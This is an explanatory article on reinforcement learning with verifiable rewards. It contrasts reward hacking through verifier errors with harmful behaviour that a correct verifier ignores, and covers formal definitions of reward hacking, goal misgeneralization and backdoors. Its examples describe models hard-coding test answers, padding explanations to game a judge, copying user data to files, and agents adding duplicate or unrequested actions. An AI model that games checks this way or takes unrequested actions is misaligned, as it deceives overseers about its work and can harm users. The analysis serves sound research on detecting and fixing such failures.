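# Reward hacking versus unconstrained behavior under a correct verifier

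## What is a verifier, and when is it correct?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using an automatic check, the verifier, which accepts or rejects each of the model's attempts at a task and so determines its reward. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with results a computer can check, and have used it to train the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The method can go wrong in two ways. A model can collect reward through a mistake in the verifier, which is reward hacking in the narrow sense, or it can earn its reward properly and also do something the verifier was not meant to check. Telling these apart requires a clear account of what a verifier does and what would make it free of mistakes.

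### One step of training

A prompt is the text that gives the model a task. A response is everything the model produces for that prompt: its reasoning, its calls to outside tools, any files it writes, and the final answer. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. For example, a policy might put a quarter of its probability on responses that end in the right answer, and training is meant to raise that share.

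Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a simple example. The prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the boxed number, and the verifier compares it with 77. The response gets a reward of 1, and any other number would get 0. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, a second trained model would instead have estimated how much people would like the response.

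Training repeats one step many times. The policy samples several responses to the same prompt; Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use eight. The verifier marks each of them 0 or 1. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each response against the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, write this score, the advantage, as

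A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

where r_i is the reward of response i, G is the size of the group, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the verifier accepts two responses out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Leaving aside some safeguards on the size of the step, the algorithm then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

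(1/G) Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

where π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y_i on prompt x, and the gradient ∇ points the way to making that response more probable. Accepted responses gain probability and rejected ones lose it. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, including tokens the verifier never looked at.

If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

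Many training runs add a penalty that keeps the policy near the model it started from. They maximize the average reward minus β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty and can be very small (Cai and colleagues use 0.001). Several recipes for reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, drop the penalty to let the policy explore further. A plain RLVR run without the penalty optimizes only the verifier's verdict.

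### Four kinds of verifier

One kind of verifier, an answer checker, compares the final answer in a response with a reference answer. It extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it equals the reference by string matching, numerical comparison within a tolerance, or computer algebra. It doesn't check how the model reached the answer.

A test suite compares a program's output with the expected output on a chosen list of inputs. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the suite checks that 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, and 10 gives 55. A program that only stored those three outputs and returned them would pass.

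A proof checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, accepts a proof only if it establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and, as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean does not check that the translation is accurate.

When a task has no checkable answer, as in much of medicine, developers use a second language model as a judge. The judge compares the response with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, such as whether the response tells a patient when to see a doctor. The results add up to a score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this as converting a fuzzy preference into a single number. The reward is then often a fraction, but each criterion can still count as a separate accept-or-reject verdict.

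### The stated property and the verdict

A developer wants many things from a response but asks the verifier to check only some of them. The stated property, S, is what the verifier is meant to check. For any prompt and response, S either holds (1) or does not (0). In the prime-number example, S is "the final answer is right". The unstated requirements, U, are everything else the developer wants, which might include sound intermediate steps or not insulting the reader. Nobody writes U out in full, and probably nobody could. The verdict, V, is the 1 or 0 that the verifier actually returns.

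A verifier is correct when its verdict agrees with the stated property on every response:

V(x, y) = S(x, y) for every prompt x and every response y.

This definition is demanding because "every response" includes responses that the policy would never produce today but might produce after another thousand steps. It also requires S to be settled without looking at the verifier. Otherwise anyone could make any verifier correct by declaring that S means "whatever this program accepts". Developers often leave S vague, though the choice can determine whether a verifier is correct. If S is "returns the right values for 0, 1 and 10", the suite of three Fibonacci tests is correct, and the program with three stored numbers has the stated property. If S is "computes the Fibonacci numbers", the suite is incorrect because it accepts the same program, which doesn't compute them. Gupta and Joshi similarly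 observe that in mathematics, aiming for right final answers is already a choice, and that a developer aiming for valid reasoning would have to count it as a verifier error when a right answer reached by flawed steps is accepted.

A verifier that is correct in this sense checks what it is meant to check, but S can still be incomplete, and the verifier's correctness implies nothing about U. DeepSeek R1 and Magistral, for instance, add a separate reward for reasoning in one consistent language. An answer checker makes no mistake when it accepts a response that switches languages but reaches the right answer. The designers also wanted consistent language, so they had to reward it explicitly, which moved that requirement from U into S.

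*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives experimental evidence of the same gap in rubrics. It separates errors of the judge from limits of the rubric on medical and scientific tasks. Stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but did not end it. Even with them, training improved completeness and other qualities that a rubric can check for as present, while judges that did not use the rubric found that factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that those judges preferred the model from before the training on 78.4% of prompts. This is not a clean test, because the strong judge was not a correct verifier in the strict sense and the judges without the rubric were themselves models. But wrong verdicts are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited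 wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, and there was no such trend under the strong judge.

### How often verifiers err

A verifier can fail to be correct in two directions. A false acceptance is a verdict of 1 on a response that lacks the stated property, and a false rejection is a verdict of 0 on a response that has it. (Most papers call these false positives and false negatives.)

Cai and colleagues give examples of a verifier accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. In the first, the problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The model copied the problem incorrectly and then printed a string of empty answer boxes, but a language-model judge accepted the response. In the second, the correct probability is 448/15625. The model gave the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, but a rule that checked for a fraction rejected it.

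They counted such errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker made 52 false rejections (10.4%) and no false acceptances. A language-model judge made 81 false rejections (16.2%) and 168 false acceptances (33.6%). Gupta and Joshi quote the same percentages, which are easy to misread because they are shares of all 500 answers, while only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. The model that wrote the answers solves about half of these problems in the paper's other tests. If that holds here, the judge accepted roughly two-thirds or more of the wrong answers.

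Rules that match answers tend to err as they did in those counts, mostly by rejecting correct responses. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually with some difference in language, format or notation. Settings also matter a great deal. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of them equal to the reference.

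Test suites tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because they check only a few inputs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of programming exercises, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejects, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong on inspection. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, an attacker who could try repeatedly found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Who writes the tests also matters. When language models wrote them, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference repair.

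For proofs, whether a verifier is correct depends almost entirely on how one states S. Lean comes about as close to a correct verifier as anything in use when S is "this proof establishes this formal statement", but not when S is "this solves the problem we had in mind". An audit of five Lean benchmarks logged 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings ranged from statements so empty that proving them shows nothing to statements that nobody could prove.

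When language-model judges err, they mostly accept responses they should reject. Replacing the answer with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an older open model, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Judges can also make this error when they grade with rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores on a criterion when the response lacks the information or action it calls for.

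A clean test record does not show that a verifier is correct. The rule checker had zero false acceptances in 500, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb its true rate on similar answers could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the test did not measure its rate on dissimilar ones. Another audited checker accepted any answer that was off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, which a test set of small numbers would not have revealed. Responses also change as models improve. One verifier that works without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

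The survey's main conclusion is that the rate of error matters less than whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. When experimenters reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, one model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they made a verifier accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The survey covers 58 studies, but the evidence is somewhat narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

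### Poison, backdoor and trigger

Everything so far assumes that the developer controls the training material, but sometimes an attacker has contributed to it. Poison is training material that an attacker plants to give the model a behavior its developer does not want. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a certain company, and then insert a security hole. Researchers who study verifier errors, including Gupta and Joshi, also use "trigger" for a feature of a response that causes a false acceptance, like the word "python" above. From here on, "trigger" refers only to the cue for a backdoor.

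## How does exploiting a verifier's error differ from doing what it correctly ignores?

Verifier exploitation means gaining reward through a false acceptance, so V = 1 and S = 0. In harmful unconstrained behavior, the verifier correctly accepts the response (V = S = 1), but the response breaks one of the developer's unstated requirements. For each such requirement, U = 1 if the response meets it and U = 0 if the response breaks it.

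Studies of verifier errors mostly concern wrong verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define a hack as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, calls the same event a silent false positive. Moya and colleagues divide all possible responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, assuming for simplicity that the verifier never rejects a correct response. A program that does its job and also leaks a password would count as correct in this scheme if S says nothing about passwords. Describing what is wrong with that program takes the third variable, U. (Published definitions of reward hacking differ on whether they would cover it.)

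### One task, two verifiers

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and S is "returns the input in ascending order, for every input". U is the developer's assumption that the function will not copy the user's data to a file.

The policy produces 1,000 responses. Of these, 200 sort correctly, but 60 of the 200 also write the user's list to a file before returning it. Another 100 store the answers to three known tests and return them when those inputs come up, without ever sorting a list. The other 700 fail, and 40 of them also write the list to a file.

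One verifier runs the three known tests and accepts 300 responses. A second verifier is exact, so it accepts only the 200 functions that really sort. The table gives the number of responses for every combination of V, S and U under each verifier.

| V | S | U | What happened | Three-test verifier | Exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right acceptance, no harm done | 140 | 140 |
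| 1 | 1 | 0 | Right acceptance, harmful unconstrained behavior | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | False acceptance | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | False acceptance of a response that also copies | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | False rejection | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | False rejection of a response that also copies | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right rejection | 660 | 760 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right rejection of a response that also copies | 40 | 40 |

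With a correct verifier, the four middle rows are empty by definition, because V and S can no longer differ. Replacing the three tests with the exact verifier therefore removes all 100 false acceptances but none of the 60 accepted copiers. Copying becomes more common among accepted responses, rising from 60 in 300 (20%) to 60 in 200 (30%), because none of the rejected hard-coders copied anything.

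The three tests wrongly accept 100 of the 800 programs that don't sort, or 12.5%, and the exact verifier wrongly accepts none. A developer who measured only the verifier's accuracy would see a clear success, but neither figure measures copying.

The case in the sixth row looks odd but could easily occur. Suppose the tests run in an environment where programs cannot write files, so a copier crashes there even though it would sort correctly on a user's machine. The verifier is then wrong about S, but its error benefits the developer.

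Most unconstrained behavior does no harm. The 200 functions that sort will differ in their variable names, comments, choice of algorithm (such as merge sort or quicksort) and the tone of any explanation. These differences don't affect whether the output is in ascending order, so a correct verifier gives all 200 the same verdict, which is usually what people want. A verifier that constrained everything would have to compare each response with a single approved program.

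### Which repair works

The remedy for hard-coding is to check S better. Ray tested this on small programming tasks, using 100 incorrect programs in each run. A verifier that accepted printed output as proof of success passed 55 of them. Requiring the function to return the right value cut that to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on those programs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies a similar fix to its optimization tasks. Its verifiers generate inputs at grading time and use different inputs to check correctness and speed, so a program cannot benefit from outputs it stored earlier.

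In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two families of language models look for accepted software repairs that are wrong, and confirm each one with a counterexample, an input on which it misbehaves. The counterexample becomes a new test only if the reference repair and every repair not labelled a false acceptance still pass it. This is a sensible safeguard against rejecting good repairs, but in the sorting task it would also protect the copiers. Because they are not false acceptances, the procedure would discard any new test that rejected them.

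The safeguard exists because a stricter check can reject correct programs. For example, if the reference program returns a new list, a test requiring the original list to stay unchanged would reject correct functions that sort in place. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS project, which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, found that in 53 of 500 tasks its new tests depended on particular behavior of the reference repair. The project revised or removed those tests. The remaining tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed before.

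To rule out copying, the developer has to check for a new property. The developer could run each function under observation and reject any that writes a file, which would leave 140 accepted responses. This in effect changes S to "sorts every input and writes no files". The exact verifier already checked the old S correctly, so that check needed no improvement.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) provides the closest real match. In AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated everyday apps, one task is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last of the reference solution's three requests, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests match each new request to an expected share by its receiver but do not count the requests. A second type of task, adding songs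 to a queue, had the same gap. Across three variants of each type, six runs with a duplicate passed.

The same tests rejected all 168 AppWorld runs in which Abrich planted missing or wrong work of the kind they were written to check. With one count added to the tests for each of the two task types, they also rejected all six duplicates and still passed all six correct runs. Abrich chose the edits to the runs after reading the verifiers' source code, so the results show that such runs can pass, but not how often agents produce them.

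Adding a property to a verifier rules out only violations of that property. Abrich also tried the repaired tests on 13 archived agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, on the song task, the agent had also started playing music, which nobody had requested. The repaired tests still accepted the run because they count songs and do not check whether the player is running. Similarly, a verifier that bans file writing in the sorting task would still accept a function that sends the list over the network. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a rubric cannot list every unrequested side effect in advance, so it adds a separate pass over the agent's actions to look for them.

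The two repairs are also separate in rubric-based training. A better judge makes fewer errors on the written criteria, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. Models trained under the strong judge also kept improving on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, while those trained under the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of their gain.

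### Does the reward depend on the behavior?

One can test this by removing the behavior and leaving the rest of the response alone. Removing the stored answers from a hard-coded program makes it fail the three tests, so its reward drops from 1 to 0. A copier without its file-writing line still sorts, so its reward stays at 1, which shows that only the hard-coder's reward depends on the behavior.

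Within a training step, GRPO also gives every accepted response in a group the same advantage, whether or not it copies anything. Abrich makes this argument about the duplicate payment request. Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's test verdicts alone, so all three would give the duplicate full reward. They would neither train a policy to stop sending duplicates nor push it toward sending them.

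Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained small models under both conditions. To explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, the models had to cite the features of the request that determined the decision. The rules were simple enough for a program to compute the true reasons for every decision, so the researchers could score each response's reasons exactly, whichever verifier supplied the reward.

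One verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, and did not penalize extra ones. In two runs, the models learned to pad their explanations. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 and 0.639. If S is "cites the features that matter and no others", the verifier wrongly gave credit to padded explanations, and training moved the models toward exploiting that error.

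Another verifier checked only whether the response gave the right decision, allow or block. If S is defined as "the decision is right", that verifier is correct and the reasons are unconstrained. The number of features cited fell from 6.2 to 4.6, and the exact score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it started. This was a single run, though, and a behavior can change even when the reward doesn't depend on it. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, one run under the decision-only verifier lost about as much in exact score, relative to a control, as a run under the verifier that rewarded padding.

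In the sorting example, copying occurs in 30% of the functions that sort and only 5% of the rest, so a reward for sorting may favor copying even though copying does not increase any function's reward.

### The line moves with S

Whether the exact verifier here is correct depends on the choice of S, as it did for the Fibonacci tests. If S also includes "writes no files", the 60 copiers become false acceptances, even though the programs are unchanged.

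Abrich's classification of the duplicate payment requests depends on this choice. He counts them as false positives because he defines a correct run as one that makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. (Computer scientists call the second requirement the frame condition.) If S were only "every coworker who owes money receives a request", the tests would have correctly passed the duplicates, which would be unconstrained behavior.

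His other benchmark, WorkArena, is easier to classify. Its agents fill in forms in office software, and its form verifier includes a script meant to set a flag if an agent changes a field outside the task. The designers had evidently made "changes no other field" part of S. But the script stored the flag in the web page, and submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled an extra field. Those verdicts were wrong by the designers' own standard. The fix was to store the flag where a page load would not erase it, which added no new requirement to S.

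S can also be too weak. If it requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies S, and a proof checker that accepts the function makes no error. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. They inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. They still considered these valid tasks, but different from the intended ones.

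Some requirements are hard to express in S. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to real software repairs, using conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. It reports 22 tasks that failed with every proof system tried, all because the repair changed nothing that such conditions could describe. Likewise, a specification that relates only a sorting function's input to its output cannot express a requirement about files.

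Once S is fixed, each response falls clearly on one side of the distinction, and that determines who has to fix the problem. Whoever wrote the check has to fix a false acceptance, but an accepted copier is a problem for the person who decided what to check. The distinction is therefore more than a matter of words, even though a skeptic can redescribe any harm the verifier ignores as a failure to state S properly.

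Both kinds of problem can appear in the same batch of accepted work. The evaluation organization METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 repairs written by AI models. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written repairs that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the issue, so if S is "fixes the issue", passing them was an error. Others fixed the issue but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and the tests correctly passed those. Still others broke other code in the project, and whether passing them was an error depends on whether S includes keeping the rest of the program working.

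### Unscored features and unvisited inputs

So far the copying has happened in plain view, in responses that the verifier accepted or rejected. It went unpunished because the verdict did not depend on it. A verifier can also have no effect on a behavior because the behavior appears only on prompts that never come up in training. The difference is visible in the quantity that training maximizes, which Moya and colleagues write (in the present notation) as

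J(θ) = E[V(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

where D is the distribution of training prompts. A feature of a response is unscored if it can vary while V(x, y) stays the same. The response still enters the average, and only the feature makes no difference to it. A prompt is unvisited if D gives it zero probability. In that case nothing the policy does on that prompt enters the average at all, including things the verifier would have rejected.

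Suppose a policy writes clean sorting functions but adds the file-writing line whenever a prompt mentions payroll, and no training prompt mentions payroll. A sample of 1,000 training responses would contain no copiers. Adding "writes no files" to S would not help, because the improved verifier would never run on a payroll prompt, so the developer would need new prompts. But new prompts alone would do nothing about the original 60 copiers, because the exact verifier would still accept functions like theirs.

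Researchers have studied behavior on unvisited inputs under the name goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term for a system that performs well in training but competently pursues an undesired goal in new situations, and they stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. The standard example is the video game CoinRun. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it, the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, so the reward contains no error. But in training, reaching the end of the level coincided with collecting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. It still did so when reaching the end no longer meant collecting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the experiment, attributes the failure to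 underspecification, meaning that the training levels were consistent with more than one account of what earned the reward.

A hard-coded program fails on inputs that nobody tried, but S covers every input to the program, so an exact verifier rejects it during training. An unvisited input, by contrast, is a prompt to the model that never occurs in training. A backdoor can involve either unvisited inputs or unscored features. If its trigger never occurs in the training prompts, the planted behavior is confined to unvisited inputs. If the trigger does occur and the responses still satisfy S, the planted behavior is an unscored feature of responses that the verifier correctly accepts.

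## Do the standard definitions of reward hacking draw this line?

The standard definitions only partly draw this line. A 2016 paper drew a similar one, but most later formal definitions compare the reward with what the designer really wants, so they can cover both cases.

### Side effects and gamed objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents with machine learning systems by where the design went wrong. Two of its five problems come from giving the system the wrong objective. In "negative side effects", the designer writes an objective about one task that gives no weight to what happens in the rest of the environment. In "reward hacking", the objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes it but defeats its purpose.

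"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates side effects with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path. The paper's example of reward hacking is a robot that cleans an office. The robot can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make new messes if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans.

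The vase and closed-eyes examples fit the distinction between unconstrained behavior and verifier exploitation well. If S is "the box is on the other side of the room", a sensor can correctly confirm it even if the robot broke the vase. If S is "the office is clean", a verifier that relies on what the robot sees will wrongly accept a dirty office when the robot closes its eyes. The robot that makes messes so it can clean them fits less well. It did clean every mess it was rewarded for, so a check on "the robot cleaned a mess" makes no error, but the robot is plainly gaming the objective. Reward hacking in the 2016 sense is therefore a little broader than verifier exploitation, because it also includes earning reward through a badly chosen S.

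Avoiding a side effect can also reduce the reward. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. If the robot has a deadline, it could lose the reward by walking around the vase, whereas a sorting function loses nothing if it stops copying files.

The two problems call for different remedies. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing changes to the environment, or learning such a penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. For reward hacking, their suggestions include careful engineering, with testing or formal verification of parts of the system, and combining several rewards so that they are harder to game. Better reward code would not stop the robot from breaking the vase. They also considered the objection that each designer should write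 side effects into the objective, and replied that side effects look similar enough across tasks to make a general solution worth seeking.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) has separate tests for the two problems. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In each test, the agent receives a reward, and a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. In the side-effects test, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and a box blocks its way. If it takes the short route, it pushes the box somewhere it cannot move it back from. A longer route keeps the move reversible. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but the performance function subtracts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner.

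Leike and colleagues use two tests for what they call reward gaming. In one, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and stepping back and forth on one tile earns as many points as going around the track. In the other, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. The tomato test is a clear case of false acceptance. The boat test is a case of false acceptance only if S is "makes progress around the track" and not "enters an arrow tile clockwise".

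The formal framework in AI Safety Gridworlds, however, puts the box, boat and tomato environments in a single category. It defines a "specification problem" as any environment in which the reward function and the performance function differ.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. It applies to a pair of reward functions, usually the proxy used in training and the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Let J_1(π) and J_2(π) be the average total reward, or return, of policy π under each of them. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

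J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Suppose the proxy is correctness, as judged by a correct verifier, and the true return is correctness plus safety. Safety is the share of responses that meet one unstated requirement.

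| Policy | Correctness (proxy return) | Safety | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In the sorting task, P would write functions that sort 80% of the time and never copy the user's data. Q's functions would sort 90% of the time and copy the data half the time. Q scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true return, so the pair of reward functions is hackable even though the verifier made no mistakes. An omitted requirement therefore counts as hackability under this definition.

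The paper's main theorem shows how hard this is to avoid. According to the abstract, two rewards can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) only if one of them is constant. The full theorem also allows the two rewards to be equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

The reason is that policies can be mixed. Let B be a policy that is always correct and safe, with a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2, and let W be one that is never correct and never safe, with returns of 0 and 0. A mixture that follows B with probability λ and W otherwise has returns of λ and 2λ. Q's proxy return of 0.9 matches the mixture's at λ = 0.9, but its true return of 1.4 matches the mixture's at λ = 0.7. At λ = 0.8, between these two values, the mixture has returns of 0.8 and 1.6, so its proxy return is lower than Q's but its true return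 is higher. The same step works for any policy whose two matching values of λ differ. The pair is therefore unhackable only if the two values are equal for every policy, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically.

This argument is enough for a language model that gives one response per prompt, because mixing two policies averages their response probabilities. The proof is harder for agents that take many steps, and Skalse and colleagues supply it. They also show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help.

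With a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions that isn't equivalent always exists, provided the policies do not all behave alike. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

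Skalse and colleagues also define a special kind of unhackable pair that comes closer to what a developer hopes for when leaving something out. R_2 is a simplification of R_1 if, for all policies π and π′ in the set,

- J_1(π) < J_1(π′) implies J_2(π) ≤ J_2(π′), and
- J_1(π) = J_1(π′) implies J_2(π) = J_2(π′),

and if at least one pair of policies has equal returns under R_2 but different returns under R_1. A simplification may turn differences into ties, but it never reverses a difference or breaks a tie. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that pays 1 for each room is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, it no longer is. The kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together (3 against 2.5), but the proxy prefers the two rooms.

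A correct verifier can be a harmless simplification of "correct and safe" for single responses and still rank policies wrongly, because training compares averages over many responses. Suppose correctness is worth 2 and safety 1. A response is then worth 3 if it is both correct and safe, 2 if it is only correct, 1 if it is only safe and 0 if it is neither. The verifier scores these 1, 1, 0 and 0, which creates ties but doesn't reverse the order of any two responses. Yet P's true return is now 2.6 and Q's is 2.3, and the verifier still scores Q higher. Giving safety less weight than correctness therefore does not make the pair of rewards unhackable.

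A constant reward cannot be hacked, because every policy earns the same amount. A verifier that accepts everything is therefore unhackable with respect to any true reward, even though it constrains nothing and falsely accepts every response that lacks S. So "unhackable" does not mean "accurate" or "safe" in this framework, and a correct verifier can still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. The definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, and training may never make that change. The definition is also symmetric, so two reward functions can count as hackable because of a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate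 change along the way. Still, they conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when the true reward expresses broad human values.

### Which return is the true one?

Moya and colleagues use the same definition but take correctness alone as the true return. A correct verifier then makes the proxy and the true return identical, so reward hacking is impossible under this definition.

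They also work out when reward hacking occurs during training, in a simplified model where the policy improves smoothly. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are incorrect, and let a dot mean the rate of change. Acceptance rises while correctness falls between some two points in training if and only if, at some moment,

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ.

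The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is incorrect, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses are accepted. In the sorting task with three tests, training might raise the number of hard-coded programs from 100 to 170 per thousand and lower the number of real sorters from 200 to 180. Acceptance would rise from 30% to 35%, and correctness would drop from 20% to 18%. With a correct verifier, q is always zero, so the left side is zero. Acceptance never falls in their model, so the condition cannot hold.

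Skalse and colleagues' definition gives no reason to prefer either choice of true return. Copying can be reward hacking if the true return includes the unstated requirements, but not if it is correctness alone.

### Correlated proxies and corrupted rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic proxy could meet the standard of unhackability. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward R̃ is a correlated proxy for the true reward R if

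r = E[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ · (R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] > 0,

where the average runs over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, J is the average reward there, and σ is the standard deviation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

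In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive as humans do. When they optimized it, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Their pandemic simulation is closer to an unstated requirement, because its proxy leaves out the political cost of certain decisions. Optimizing that proxy without restraint lowered the true reward from −12.26 under the base policy to −29.57. They count this as reward hacking, even though the proxy had only omitted a cost.

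Both verifiers in the sorting task would pass their first condition. If the true reward gives equal weight to sorting and to not copying, the exact verifier's verdicts correlate with it at about 0.73 over the 1,000 responses, and the three-test verifier's at about 0.58. Under this condition, the exact verifier is just a better proxy, and there is no distinction between errors and omissions.

The second condition depends on where training starts. A run that goes from P to Q is reward hacking, because the true return falls from 1.8 to 1.4. If the base policy had scored 0.5 on both correctness and safety, the same Q would count as an improvement, even though half of its functions copy the user's data. Verifier exploitation can also fall outside the definition if real gains outweigh it. The definition is therefore useful for deciding whether a training run did more harm than good, but less useful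 for finding out what went wrong.

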